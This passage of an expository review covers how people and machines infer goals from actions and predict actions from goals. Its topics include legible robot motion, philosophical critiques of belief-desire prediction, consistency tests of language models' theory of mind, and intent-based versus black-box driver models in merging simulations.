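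The researchers' model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café. A model that left out temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the trip to the café as random error, which also made its forecasts of later choices vaguer. In this case, allowing for a bias would help both to predict choices and to infer preferences. But Evans and colleagues also mention someone who smokes every day and wishes they could stop. A model could predict that person's smoking very well without identifying what they value.

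### When a robot's hand gives away its goal

People working beside a robot also have to infer its goals from its movements. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish *predictable* motion, which matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, from *legible* motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. They compare this to handwriting, since people scribble in their usual hand in a diary but write more carefully when someone else has to read the page.

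Both definitions start from a cost $C$, which stands for what the observer thinks the robot is trying to keep low, such as the length of its path. A path $\xi$ has a predictability score of $\exp(-C[\xi])$, so the cheapest path is the most predictable. For legibility, the observer asks how efficiently the movement so far leads to each goal $G$:

$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \propto P(G)\,\exp\big(V_G(S) - V_G(Q)\big)$$

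$V_G(S)$ is the lowest cost of reaching $G$ from the starting point $S$, and $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest cost from the hand's current position $Q$. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the movement, with more weight on the early part.

Suppose two objects stand 2 units apart, 10 units in front of a robot's hand, and the robot is reaching for the one on the right. Let the cost of a path be its length, and suppose the observer starts out thinking both goals equally likely. If the hand moves straight to the right object, then halfway there it is 5.02 units from that object and 5.22 from the left one, so the observer gives the right object a probability of only 0.55. If the hand instead swings out to 2 units right of centre at the halfway line, the distances are 5.10 and 5.83, and the probability rises to 0.68. The swing makes the path 0.43 units longer, which lowers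 the path's predictability score by 35%.

The best path for one purpose is therefore not the best for the other, although both are scored using the same model of what the observer expects. The robot that swings its hand out is doing the same thing as the teachers who looped over safe squares on the coloured tiles.

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch slowed-down videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human, each reaching in a direct or an exaggerated way. Some participants drew the path they expected and then rated, from 1 to 7, how well the video matched it. Direct reaches scored 0.8 points higher on average than exaggerated ones. Other participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, exaggerated reaches averaged 6.75 and direct ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. Both differences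 were statistically significant, but the type of reach explained only about 2% of the variation in the scores.

The direct reach was more predictable for the dot. Dragan and Srinivasa report the same for the human, although the p-value they print, 0.28, would not be significant and may be a misprint. For HERB, people found the exaggerated reach at least as predictable as the direct one. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move and got five different answers, so these people had no shared idea of what was efficient for such a robot. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought it would move one joint at a time.

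In a second study, with 297 usable responses, the researchers varied how far the dot could stray from the direct path. Moderate exaggeration made the goal clearer, but further exaggeration didn't make it any clearer. They then showed 90 people only the first half of a path. With extreme exaggeration, people were less confident about the goal than with moderate exaggeration, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object. The formula can't produce that answer because its list of goals doesn't include "neither".

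Legibility seems to matter when people and robots work together. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, found that legible motion led to more fluent collaboration than predictable motion did.

### Predicting without beliefs and desires

All of this work assumes that people look for something behind an action, such as a goal. The philosopher Kristin Andrews (2012), in *Do Apes Read Minds?*, argues that everyday prediction mostly works in other ways. If she hands a bank teller a withdrawal slip for $100, she expects $100 without needing to consider what the teller believes or wants. She expects the same from a cash machine, because both have always paid out before and both are there to do that.

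Andrews lists four methods of predicting behaviour from social psychology. People predict from the situation someone is in, from what they would do themselves, from stereotypes and from personality traits. They also rely on past behaviour and on the rule that people generally do what they say they will. In an example from Dennett, a woman expects her husband home with a bottle of wine because she has worked out what he believes and wants. Andrews replies that the husband promised to bring the wine, and that people usually keep promises that are easy to keep.

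She also argues that knowing what someone believes and wants is often not enough to predict what they will do. Suppose Curt wants an ice cream and likes ten of the flavours on offer. We can rule out the other flavours, but we can't tell which of the ten he will choose. If he orders pistachio 80% of the time, we can predict his choice much better from that record.

Beliefs and desires matter more for explaining actions than for predicting them, though Andrews thinks that people explain actions in other ways too. She rejects the assumption, made by many philosophers, that prediction and explanation are the same process run in opposite directions. Suppose Brenda discovers that her husband has had an affair, and she doesn't want to be married to a cheat. If she leaves him, her discovery and her desire explain why. But a friend who knew about both beforehand would be unwise to predict that she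 would leave, since many couples stay together after an affair.

Brenda's case does show that a good explanation can be a poor basis for a forecast, but a single model can produce the same result. Suppose that in a given year 10% of spouses discover an affair, that 30% of those marriages end, and that 2% of the others do. Someone who knows of an affair should still expect the marriage to last, with a probability of 70%. Someone who knows only that a marriage has ended should think an affair the likelier story:

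$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.30}{0.10 \times 0.30 + 0.90 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.030}{0.048} \approx 0.63$$

Both answers come from the same three numbers. To show that people use separate processes, Andrews needs evidence about how they actually make predictions.

Some of Andrews's evidence concerns how badly people predict each other's behaviour. In an experiment by Shaun Nichols and colleagues, people who had chosen a lottery ticket from three wanted $6.29 on average to sell it back, while people who had been handed one wanted $1.60. Other people watched a video of one of these procedures and predicted the price. Their predictions averaged $4.62 and $3.47, respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant. If people predicted others by running their own decision-making on someone else's situation, they should have done better. Andrews also cites research in which people would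 have predicted their own and others' behaviour more accurately by asking what most people in that situation do.

These results count against one theory of how people use beliefs and desires, and against the idea that people are superb predictors. They don't show how often people use each method. The philosopher Alvin Goldman accepts that adults use shortcuts, but suggests that they build many of them from earlier cases in which they imagined the other person's beliefs and desires. Andrews answers that infants anticipate actions although there is no evidence that they attribute beliefs to anyone. This is a good argument against the claim that people predict from beliefs. It is weaker against the claim that they predict from goals, because Woodward's infants do seem to have attributed a goal, and Andrews herself accepts that people have goals that don't take the form of beliefs and desires.

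One could also object that predicting from traits still involves attributing wants, because calling someone generous implies something about what they want. Andrews (2008), in *It's in your nature*, replies that people can use traits without attributing any particular belief or desire. People sometimes predict behaviour from a trait that the person would deny having, so the trait can't be that person's own reason for acting.

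The two lines of research also looked at different situations. The aliens in the mazes had no jobs, reputations or promises to keep, so participants had little to go on except their movements. By contrast, people can predict almost everything the bank teller does from the teller's role. People may well infer goals from movements when they meet something unfamiliar and rely on roles and habits the rest of the time.

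### Human judgement as a model for machines

The experiments give fairly strong evidence that people can reason from actions to goals and from goals to actions, and that they allow for mistakes and temptation. They don't show that a machine should work the same way. The circles and the walker were invented and had no true goal or preference, so a model's match with people's judgements couldn't show whether those judgements were right. Qian's actors and Dragan and Srinivasa's robots did have real targets, but those were objects within reach, not preferences. Baker and colleagues say people's models of each other may be simpler than people really are, just as their intuitions about falling objects are simpler than physics. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement among the priorities for further work.

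A machine can store the orders of a million ice cream customers, so it can rely on habits in many cases where a person would have to think about wants. But it may lack the background knowledge that let people see a detour past a donut shop as an effort of will. Its designers also cannot assume that its predictions of what people do agree with its inferences about what they want, so researchers have started to test language models on both.

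Human judgement matters more directly when a robot has to make its own goal clear, because its designers need to know how people infer goals, including the mistakes they make. The five people each expected something different of HERB, which suggests that one model of the observer may not be enough.

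## Tests of whether language models' predictions and inferences agree

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can predict what someone with certain wants and beliefs will do, and it can infer the wants and beliefs behind something a person did. If the predictions and inferences both come from one model of how people behave, Bayes' rule relates them, so researchers can check one set against the other without looking inside the system.

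Suppose Jason is standing next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. He thinks that the box holds only apples and the basket only oranges. A language model forecasts what he will do:

| What Jason likes | Probability that he opens the basket |
|---|---|
| Both fruits | 10% |
| Only apples | 10% |
| Only oranges | 90% |

Jason walks over and opens the basket. If all three tastes were equally likely beforehand, the probability that he likes only oranges is now

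$$\frac{0.9}{0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 0.82$$

The answer "he probably likes both" is inconsistent with the model's own forecasts. This check works even if the forecasts are wrong, but the result depends on the starting probabilities. If the model had started with an 80% probability that Jason likes both fruits and 10% for each of the other tastes, the consistent answer would be a 50% probability that he likes both.

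### GPT-4o, fruit and films

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, ran this kind of test on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. (Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict what others do from their beliefs and desires.) In the story, Jason chooses between a box and a basket. Each container held apples, oranges or both, Jason had a belief about what each one held, and he liked apples, oranges or both, which makes 243 versions of the story. GPT-4o had to name the container he would open. The researchers measured its forecast by the probability it gave to "box" and to "basket" as the next word.

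They then wrote a second task with the same logic. Someone at a foreign film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Each film is an action film, a romance or both, and the person has beliefs about which is which but can't ask because they don't speak the language. A long wait replaces the long walk, and every version of the fruit story has an exact counterpart. A system that applied one general model of people should therefore give matching answers in the two tasks. These are the correlations between GPT-4o's answers:

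| Question | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| What will the person do? | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| What does the person believe? | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| What does the person want? | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| What does the person believe and want? | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

The fruit task is easy, because walking to the basket makes sense in only 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, those in which Jason thinks the box holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he likes. Judged on this task alone, GPT-4o looked competent. Its forecasts agreed best with a rule-based model of human reasoning that took account of distance, beliefs and desires, and less well with versions that left some of these out.

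Muchovej and colleagues also ran two consistency checks within each task. In the first, they used Bayes' rule to work out what GPT-4o should infer, given its own forecasts, and compared this with what it did infer. In the second, more lenient check, they gave GPT-4o the wants and beliefs it had inferred from an action and tested whether it then forecast that action. In both tasks, GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect agreement they expected on both checks.

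They conclude that its predictions are unrelated to its inferences, which is a stronger claim than the result supports, because a system with a single but noisy model of people would also fall short of perfect agreement. The lenient check is also hard to interpret without a chance level. If Jason opened the box, 23 of the 27 combinations would explain it, so a random guess would pass 85% of the time, but if he opened the basket, it would pass only 15% of the time. The paper also gives no scores for people, who might not treat a 50-step walk and an 85-minute wait as equivalent. Still, the correlation is very low for wants, which an assistant most needs to infer correctly.

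### What newer models do

The GPT-4o results date from November 2024, and later models do better on at least some related tasks. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a story about someone with a false belief about which container an object is in. GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100% to the container that fitted the person's belief and 0% to the one that held the object, while GPT-4o's answers varied widely. Human adults given a similar problem in 2007 put too much probability on the true location because they knew it themselves. The 2026 study tested only the step from a belief to a prediction.

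*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested the other step, from actions to an inference. The models repeatedly played a simple game against an opponent of one of two types. If, for example, the first type plays A 80% of the time and the second 40%, the odds in favour of the first type should double each time the opponent plays A. The researchers compared changes like this with the changes in the models' own estimates, which they got both by asking the models and by decoding their internal activity.

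For Llama 3.1 70B, the decoded estimates moved by about the right amount in the early rounds and by too little later. Across the models tested, which also included Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, the correlation between the decoded changes and the correct ones fell below half its initial value by round 10. In the early rounds, the stated estimates followed Bayes' rule less closely than the decoded ones. The prompt told the models how each type played, so the test compares their inferences with correct forecasts rather than their own. A model that also misjudged how the opponents would play could therefore fail the test and still be consistent with itself.

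Consistency may improve as models do. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models revise their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' rule. That study was about propositions in general, though, and a model could handle those well but still be poor at inferring what somebody wants.

### Inferring a belief and using it

Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed box of cereal with moths inside. We can ask whether the shopper knows about the moths, and whether the shopper will pay for the box or complain. *SimpleToM* (2024) introduced a large set of short stories with paired questions like these, and found that the leading models of the time were much better at inferring what a character knows than at predicting what the character will do.

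In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three fairly small models on these same stories. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the questions about what a character knew but only 28.9% of those about what the character would do. Guessing between the two options would have scored 50%, so the model was repeating a mistake, perhaps predicting what a fully informed person would do. Adding a reminder of the character's mental state to the prompt raised its score to 63.2%, so much of the problem was that the model wasn't using what it could already infer. The gap was far smaller on another set of stories. On a third set, which follows people's mental states over time, one model did better on the harder questions, which required applying those mental states, than on the easier ones.

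Results for frontier models are more mixed. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheduling problem in which five people have to fit five meetings into 16 slots. Some of them learn that an existing appointment can't move, while the others keep relying on old calendars. A model reads the whole story and has to identify what a given person believes about all 80 calendar entries. Separately, it has to produce the best plan given that person's information, even if the information is out of date. This amounts to predicting what a perfectly rational but possibly misinformed person would propose.

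| Model | All beliefs right | Best plan found | Best plan found when given the beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93% | 81% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96% | 89% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11% | 52% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3% | 13% | 35% |

Claude inferred every belief correctly and still missed the best plan in almost a third of cases. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model rarely got all the beliefs right but found the best plan about half the time, which is possible because a plan may depend on only a few of the 80 entries. Scheduling is also hard in itself, and supplying the correct beliefs closed less than half of Claude's gap and none of GPT-6.1 Sol's. Yin and colleagues also asked the models where a person in a house would look for an object, given that person's beliefs. Five of the six models made no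 mistakes, and the sixth made two in 218. So current models can make simple forecasts almost perfectly when they are given the beliefs.

Models do worse on tests that require them to act jointly with others. *EnactToM* (2026) tested seven frontier models on a set of hard tasks. They averaged 45% on questions about what their partners believed, but none completed any of the tasks reliably. Gemini-Pro had the highest score on the questions, 63%, but finished only 7% of the tasks. Joint action requires planning and communication as well as predicting what the partner will do, so these results are weaker evidence about prediction than those from the stories.

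A model may also answer a question about a belief correctly by using mechanisms that aren't specific to minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found components that track any mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world, whether the representation is a false belief or an out-of-date photograph. They leave open whether the model has other mechanisms specific to beliefs.

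A mismatch detector might predict where someone will look for their keys, but not whether they would rather take the bus. These newer tests are nearly all about what people know and barely cover what people want, where GPT-4o did worst. None of them compares a current model's answers to both of Muchovej and colleagues' questions, so it is still unknown whether today's best models would give answers that agree.

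### Building the link in

Engineers can also make a system's inferences follow from its predictions. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that must infer what a person is trying to build. The robot's language model lists what the person would plausibly do under each possible goal, then compares the lists with what the person has done. This calculation is slow when there are many possible goals, so *MindZero* (2026) trains a model to give the probability of each goal directly. This saves time, but the agreement between inferences and predictions then depends on how well the training worked.

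A system for predicting how people respond to wildfires is better evidence that the link is useful, because its data come from real decisions. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (Chen, Cova and colleagues, 2026) uses surveys of people who had been through large fires, including the Kincade and Marshall fires. The system has six hidden variables for beliefs such as "my home is in danger", and it is trained without data on what anyone actually believed. One part estimates these beliefs from what a person observed and did, and another estimates them from the observations alone. Training brings the two estimates closer together while making the recorded actions as likely as possible.

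With Qwen3-8B as its language model, the system correctly predicted 84% of people's intermediate actions, each from four options, and 92% of their final decisions about whether to evacuate. The best competing method predicted 68% and 78% correctly, and the language model alone predicted 28% and 69%. For most of the six beliefs, the system's hidden variables also matched people's own survey ratings more closely than the competing methods' estimates did.

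Actions alone didn't achieve this because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the forecasts would stay the same if "my home is in danger" and its opposite swapped places inside the system. This is the same problem as Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation, in which a person wants the opposite and acts against that want. Chen and colleagues solved it by tying each variable to the language model's reading of the sentence, so part of the inference comes from what the language model had already learned. Their main comparison also lacks a black-box predictor trained on the same actions, so some of the gain may come just from having that training data.

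Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, but with simulated pedestrians. The pedestrians walked to one of 24 places based on their tastes and their beliefs about which places were open. One network had to predict the destination from the path so far and its own estimates of those tastes and beliefs. A second network was trained the same way, with the same labels for tastes and beliefs, but could bypass the estimates. When pedestrians had combinations of false beliefs that were absent from the training data, the first network correctly predicted 34% of destinations from half the path, and the second 28%. From the whole path, they correctly predicted 52% and 44%, respectively.

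The advantage came from modelling wants. When the researchers removed the part that estimated tastes, accuracy dropped substantially, but removing the part that estimated beliefs changed it by less than one percentage point on the ordinary tests. The belief estimates were poor, often failing to identify which places a pedestrian wrongly thought were closed. The simulation also favoured modelling wants and beliefs, because its pedestrians chose by combining the two.

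### Language models as the ones observed

Researchers have also tried to infer what a language model wants from what it does. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b fetch a key and walk through a locked door on a small grid. They used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much the model valued each position, then used those estimates to predict its moves. They predicted 29% of moves correctly when the model had to move at once, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four directions, and 45% when it could reason first. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway. Inverse reinforcement learning treats each move as evidence of what the model values, so moves like these distort its estimates.

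Abels and colleagues, who gave language models 24 personas with different priorities, had the advantage of knowing what the answer should be. Their models, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, chose between 0 and 10 tokens to contribute or use in each round. The probability of each choice $a$ was

$$P(a) = (1-\epsilon)\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a) + \omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a)\big] + \frac{\epsilon}{11}$$

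$p_{\text{full}}$ is the softmax choice probability for a player who thinks ahead to the end of the game, and $p_{\text{one}}$ is the probability for a player who looks one round ahead. Both allow for a habit of repeating the last move. $\omega$ is how often the player is shortsighted, and $\epsilon$ is how often it picks at random. Suppose the far-sighted player would contribute four tokens with probability 0.5 and the shortsighted one with probability 0.1. With $\omega = 0.3$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the forecast for four tokens is 0.9 × (0.35 + 0.03) + 0.009, or about 35%.

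Abels and colleagues fitted the preferences and these decision errors together on three quarters of the scenarios, then forecast choices in the rest. This method forecast choices better than assuming optimal planning did. It also did better than fixing the preferences at those in the instructions and fitting only the errors, on all six of their measures and in every game. So the best forecasts came from preferences that differed somewhat from the assigned ones.

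Some of these differences were large. Personas told to care only about the environment should have had an environmental weight of 1. The average estimate was 0.99 in a game about preventing a shared loss but 0.42 in one about a shared resource. In the resource game, taking less can both protect the resource and raise a player's own earnings, so either motive could explain it. Abels and colleagues say that fitting preferences and errors together doesn't prove there is only one way to separate them.

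The researchers also gave the models standard questionnaires from behavioural economics, without any persona. In their answers, all three models weighted their own and their partner's payoffs about equally, but in the games they gave the partner's payoff almost no weight. Forecasts based on the questionnaires underestimated how much the models would earn for themselves. Forecasts based on a different game did better, and usually picked the right action at least as often as forecasts that assumed a model would pursue its instructions perfectly. The partners in all these games followed fixed rules stated in the prompt, so the researchers didn't have to infer what the models expected their partners to do, something they would have had to do with people.

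## Simulated driving: modelling drivers with goals or without

A self-driving car plans its movements using forecasts of what other drivers will do, so engineers can also score a forecast by how well the car drives. Swamy and colleagues (2019) used this test in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction), which they believed made the first direct comparison between robots that treat people as having goals and robots that don't. In their simulation, a robot car has to merge into a lane where a human driver, also simulated, is already travelling. The robot gets the highest reward for merging quickly in front of the driver.

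### Three robots and their data

The intent-based robot assumes that the driver maximises a reward function, a weighted sum of features such as keeping clear of other cars. It works like this:

1. Estimate the weights from recordings of the driver.
2. Take a candidate plan for the robot's own car and work out which path would then earn the driver the most, assuming that the driver knows the plan.
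3. Score the plan against that path.
4. Adjust the plan slightly and go back to step 2, until no small change improves the score.

The black-box robot uses the same kind of planner, but its forecasts come from a neural network fitted to the driver's actions. The model-free robot has no model of the driver and doesn't plan ahead. It uses a standard algorithm called PPO to try random variations on its own actions and do more of whatever led to a high reward. It also has to learn how its own car responds to the controls.

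Both driver models started from recordings of a person driving with nobody else to react to. They then received data in which the driver interacted with a robot car, and the black-box network got three different kinds:

| Robot | How the robot car drove in the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intent-based | At constant speed near the driver | Merged ahead from the start, and improved with data |
| Black-box | At constant speed near the driver | Stayed behind |
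| Black-box | As the black-box robot itself chose to drive | Stayed behind |
| Black-box | Near-ideally, using the true model of the driver | Matched the intent-based robot, with about ten times the data |
| Model-free | By its own trial and error | Did worse, with several orders of magnitude more data |

The fourth row is somewhat uncertain. The paper's text describes this robot as catching up, but the caption of the main plot says it still waited, on average, for the person to pass.

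### Why the black-box robot waited

Before either model had any data on interaction, their forecasts were almost the same, but they responded differently to changes in the robot's plan. Suppose both models forecast that the driver will continue at 25 metres per second. If the robot's plan changes to edge a metre towards the lane, the network still forecasts 25, because nothing in its data links the driver's speed to other cars. The intent-based model might forecast 23, because a driver who wants to avoid a collision would brake. A planner that improves its plan by small adjustments can therefore find a way to move into the gap with the intent-based model but not with the network.

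The recordings of a robot at constant speed did show drivers reacting, but only mildly, and the network couldn't extrapolate to the strong reaction that a merge requires. Letting the robot collect its own data didn't help either, because the robot always waited, so its data had no examples of drivers making room for it.

A small calculation shows how firmly this can hold a robot in place. Suppose that merging ahead earns 10 points if the driver yields and costs 50 if the driver doesn't, while waiting earns 2. Merging is the better choice if the probability $p$ of yielding satisfies

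$$10p - 50(1-p) > 2, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 0.87$$

A predictor with no examples might put $p$ at 0.5, so the robot waits. Waiting produces no examples, so the estimate is still 0.5 after a thousand trips. If drivers really yield 95% of the time, merging would earn 7 points on average, and the robot gives up 5 points on every trip by waiting. If the predictor estimates $p$ as (yields + 1)/(merges + 2), six merges in which the driver yielded would raise the estimate to 7/8, which is high enough for the robot to merge.

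*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, describes the same problem in learned simulators generally, which do not reliably predict the effects of actions outside their data.

The intent-based robot avoided getting stuck because its designers had built in the assumption that drivers dislike collisions. Swamy and colleagues point out that it could have got stuck too if it had started with different weights and its data had contained no influence between the cars. Its advantage therefore came mainly from an assumption about drivers in general, and hardly at all from what it had inferred about this driver. The assumption was also correct by design, since the simulated driver maximised a reward function of the kind the robot's model assumed.

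### Drivers who break the assumptions

Swamy and colleagues therefore changed the driver in eight ways that the robot's designers might not have foreseen:

| Driver | What changed |
|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Can't see cars outside two 45-degree cones |
| Over-cautious | Swerves out of the lane if the robot angles slightly towards it |
| Short-sighted | Plans only one step ahead |
| Uneven distance | Minds cars in front and behind more than cars alongside |
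| Limited controls | Can turn and accelerate only half as hard |
| Protective of blind spots | Dislikes having a car in them |
| Panicking | Has limited controls, and stops if a car is less than two lengths behind |
| Aggressive | Tries to stay just in front of the robot |

They left out the model-free robot, which was already too far behind. The intent-based robot did better at first with every driver. With enough data the black-box robot caught up in most cases, but to the researchers' surprise it never overtook. (*Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality* summarises the results as if it had. Overtaking is what Swamy and colleagues expect in general, if the data are of the right kind.)

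Some of this was luck, because several changes made the driver slower, and a slow driver is easy to merge in front of. With the aggressive driver, the intent-based robot wrongly forecast that the driver would slow down, merged in front and earned more reward than the black-box robot, whose reward didn't improve with more data.

The explanation lies in the planner, which looked only a short way ahead. These invented scores show how a wrong forecast can help such a planner:

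| Plan | Next two seconds, accurate forecast | Next two seconds, wrong forecast | Whole trip, as it turns out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead | −3 | 1 | 7 |
| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 4 |

With the accurate forecast, the planner calculates that merging would lose 3 points, so it stays behind. It merges when given the wrong forecast, because it then calculates a gain of 1 point, and merging is the better decision over the whole trip. The error in the forecast cancels out the planner's error of not looking far enough ahead, so a planner that looked further ahead would not have needed the wrong forecast.

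The robot was wrong about what the aggressive driver wanted and would do, and as a result it earned more of the reward that the researchers had assigned to it. The driver wanted to stay in front, so presumably viewed the manoeuvre less favourably.

Finally, Swamy and colleagues took models trained on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones without retraining. The intent-based model generally transferred better. With the slower drivers, it earned even more reward than with the original, while the network forecast poorly because its training data contained no driving like theirs. Both models performed about as well as before with the over-cautious driver and the one who protected blind spots, since these two behaved much like the original.

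The researchers write that their work doesn't settle which kind of model to use. It covers one task, one intent-based model and hypothetical drivers, and in another environment the wrong forecasts could combine badly with the short horizon instead of well. In some tasks, forecasts hardly matter. If a robot comes up behind someone and accelerates to make them move over, random forecasts may work as well as accurate ones. The researchers also think that better exploration, or recordings of people interacting with each other, could free the black-box robot without ideal data.

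### Perfect forecasts and realistic drivers

The gap between accurate and useful forecasts has turned up again in newer systems. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, tested planners that combine forecasting and planning closely. They ran each one with its own learned forecasts, with perfect forecasts of what the other cars would do, and with none. The scores run from 0 to 100 and reward progress, safety and comfort. One set of tests has 1,118 mostly routine situations, and the other has 80 difficult ones, such as changing lanes in dense traffic:

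| Planner | Routine: learned | Routine: perfect | Routine: none | Difficult: learned | Difficult: perfect | Difficult: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP | 68 | 64 | 55 | 37 | 25 | 22 |
| GameFormer | 35 | 35 | 27 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| DIPP | 78 | 79 | 57 | 21 | 13 | 13 |
| GameFormer with DIPP | 81 | 81 | 51 | 21 | 19 | 13 |

Having some forecast clearly helped, but replacing a learned forecast with a perfect one barely improved scores in routine traffic and lowered every score in difficult traffic. For DIPP in difficult traffic, a perfect forecast was no better than none. In one case, DTPP hit a pedestrian when it was given the pedestrian's exact future path, but avoided the same pedestrian when it used its own inaccurate forecast. Across the difficult situations, perfect forecasts reduced DTPP's collisions, but its overall score still fell.

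The researchers suspected that the planners were choosing from poor options. Knowing that a gap will open in the next lane is useless to a planner that never considers changing lanes. They added candidate plans that changed lanes to a simple rule-based planner that had always kept to its lane, and its score in the difficult situations rose from 42 to 64. With the same number of candidates but no lane changes, it scored 43. The improved planner forecast that every other car would continue at constant velocity, the assumption Dragan had compared to a ball rolling across a floor. The other cars in the tests followed a simple rule for keeping their distance, and real drivers would negotiate more, so this doesn't refute Dragan. But it does suggest that forecasts weren't holding these planners back.

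Engineers also use driver models as practice partners for robots learning to drive. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, asked whether robots learn best from the most realistic partner. They compared eight simulated drivers: three based on traffic engineers' rules, three neural networks fitted to recordings from German motorways, and two that accelerated and steered at random. None of them inferred rewards. A robot trained against each driver and then drove among versions of all eight.

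No measure of realism reliably identified the best partner. One measure compared the distributions of driving features, such as speed and following distance, in simulated and recorded traffic. The most realistic driver by that measure was a neural network with a crash rate of 63%, and it was also the best partner, or as good as the best. But when Jiang and colleagues applied the same kind of measure to a second task, in which a person hands an object to a robot, the model that scored as most realistic was the worst partner of the six.

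Training a robot with the same kind of driver it would later meet wasn't always best either. Among cars that followed one of the rule-based models, the robot trained with that model earned 26.9, and five of the other seven robots earned more. Jiang and colleagues suggest that practising with difficult drivers may make a robot more robust, up to a point. The random drivers crashed even more often than the networks did, and robots learned little from them.

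### Predictors that respond to the robot's plan

Swamy and colleagues hoped for hybrid models that would rely on assumptions about intent when data were scarce and have a learned model's flexibility when data were plentiful. Several newer systems combine learned forecasts with explicit planning, though not quite in that way.

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that generates traffic movements step by step, much as a language model generates words. The network contains no explicit goals, but unlike an ordinary forecaster, it takes the robot's candidate plan as an input. The planner samples many random candidates, uses the network to generate several possible reactions to each, and scores each candidate by its expected penalty and risk of collision. It then blends the candidates,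 giving exponentially more weight to the better-scoring ones, and repeats the process a moment later.

This deals with the problem of the waiting robot in a different way. The type of network it uses learns from large collections of real traffic data, in which people make room for each other all the time, so the forecast can change with the plan even if no robot has ever merged in the data. If the car edges towards a gap and the driver behind slows down, the network also assigns a higher probability to that driver yielding, so the car can learn how willing a driver is to cooperate by testing it.

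In a simulated lane merge, the system succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a version that forecast the other cars' movements before planning its own. Mustafa and colleagues report 20 runs, but all their merge rates are multiples of one sixteenth, so there may have been 16 runs, with 12 successful merges against 6. On a motorway slip road, their system had no collisions in 20 runs and the other version had two.

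Three other versions also made their forecasts depend on the robot's plan, but each left something out, such as the possibility of more than one reaction. They collided in 15% to 25% of the slip-road runs because they were too sure that the approaching car would yield. The black-box robot of 2019 had the opposite, less dangerous fault. The drivers in these tests were simulated too. Knaup, D'sa and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion*, tested a planner that also probes other drivers, using physical hardware in traffic that people controlled.

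A hybrid closer to what Swamy and colleagues had in mind comes from Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*. A learned predictor first gives each possible path $T$ of another car a probability $P_0(T)$. The planner then adjusts these probabilities by assuming that the driver is seeking a reward $R$ for making progress, driving comfortably and avoiding collisions. After one round, the adjusted probability is

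$$P(T) \propto P_0(T)\,\exp\big(c\,R(T)\big)$$

This is the softmax formula with the predictor's forecast as a starting point and $c$ in place of $\beta$. $c$ is the probability, updated by Bayes' rule, that the adjusted forecast explains the driver's recent movements better than the original one. Suppose the predictor gives a driver a 30% chance of yielding, and carrying on would give the driver 2 fewer units of reward than yielding. With $c = 1$ the chance of yielding rises to 76%, with $c = 0.2$ it rises only to 39%, and with $c = 0$ it stays at 30%. If a driver keeps behaving in ways that the assumed rewards can't explain, the car falls back on the black-box forecast.

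The planner in *Driving is a Game* scored 11% higher than the best existing planners on difficult lane changes. Assuming that drivers have goals still seems to improve a modern predictor when cars have to negotiate. But the engineers chose the rewards by hand, so the car infers how far to trust those rewards and does not learn what a particular driver cares about. None of these newer studies repeats the 2019 comparison between a robot that inferred a driver's reward function and one that worked without one.

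### Learning to drive without a model of people

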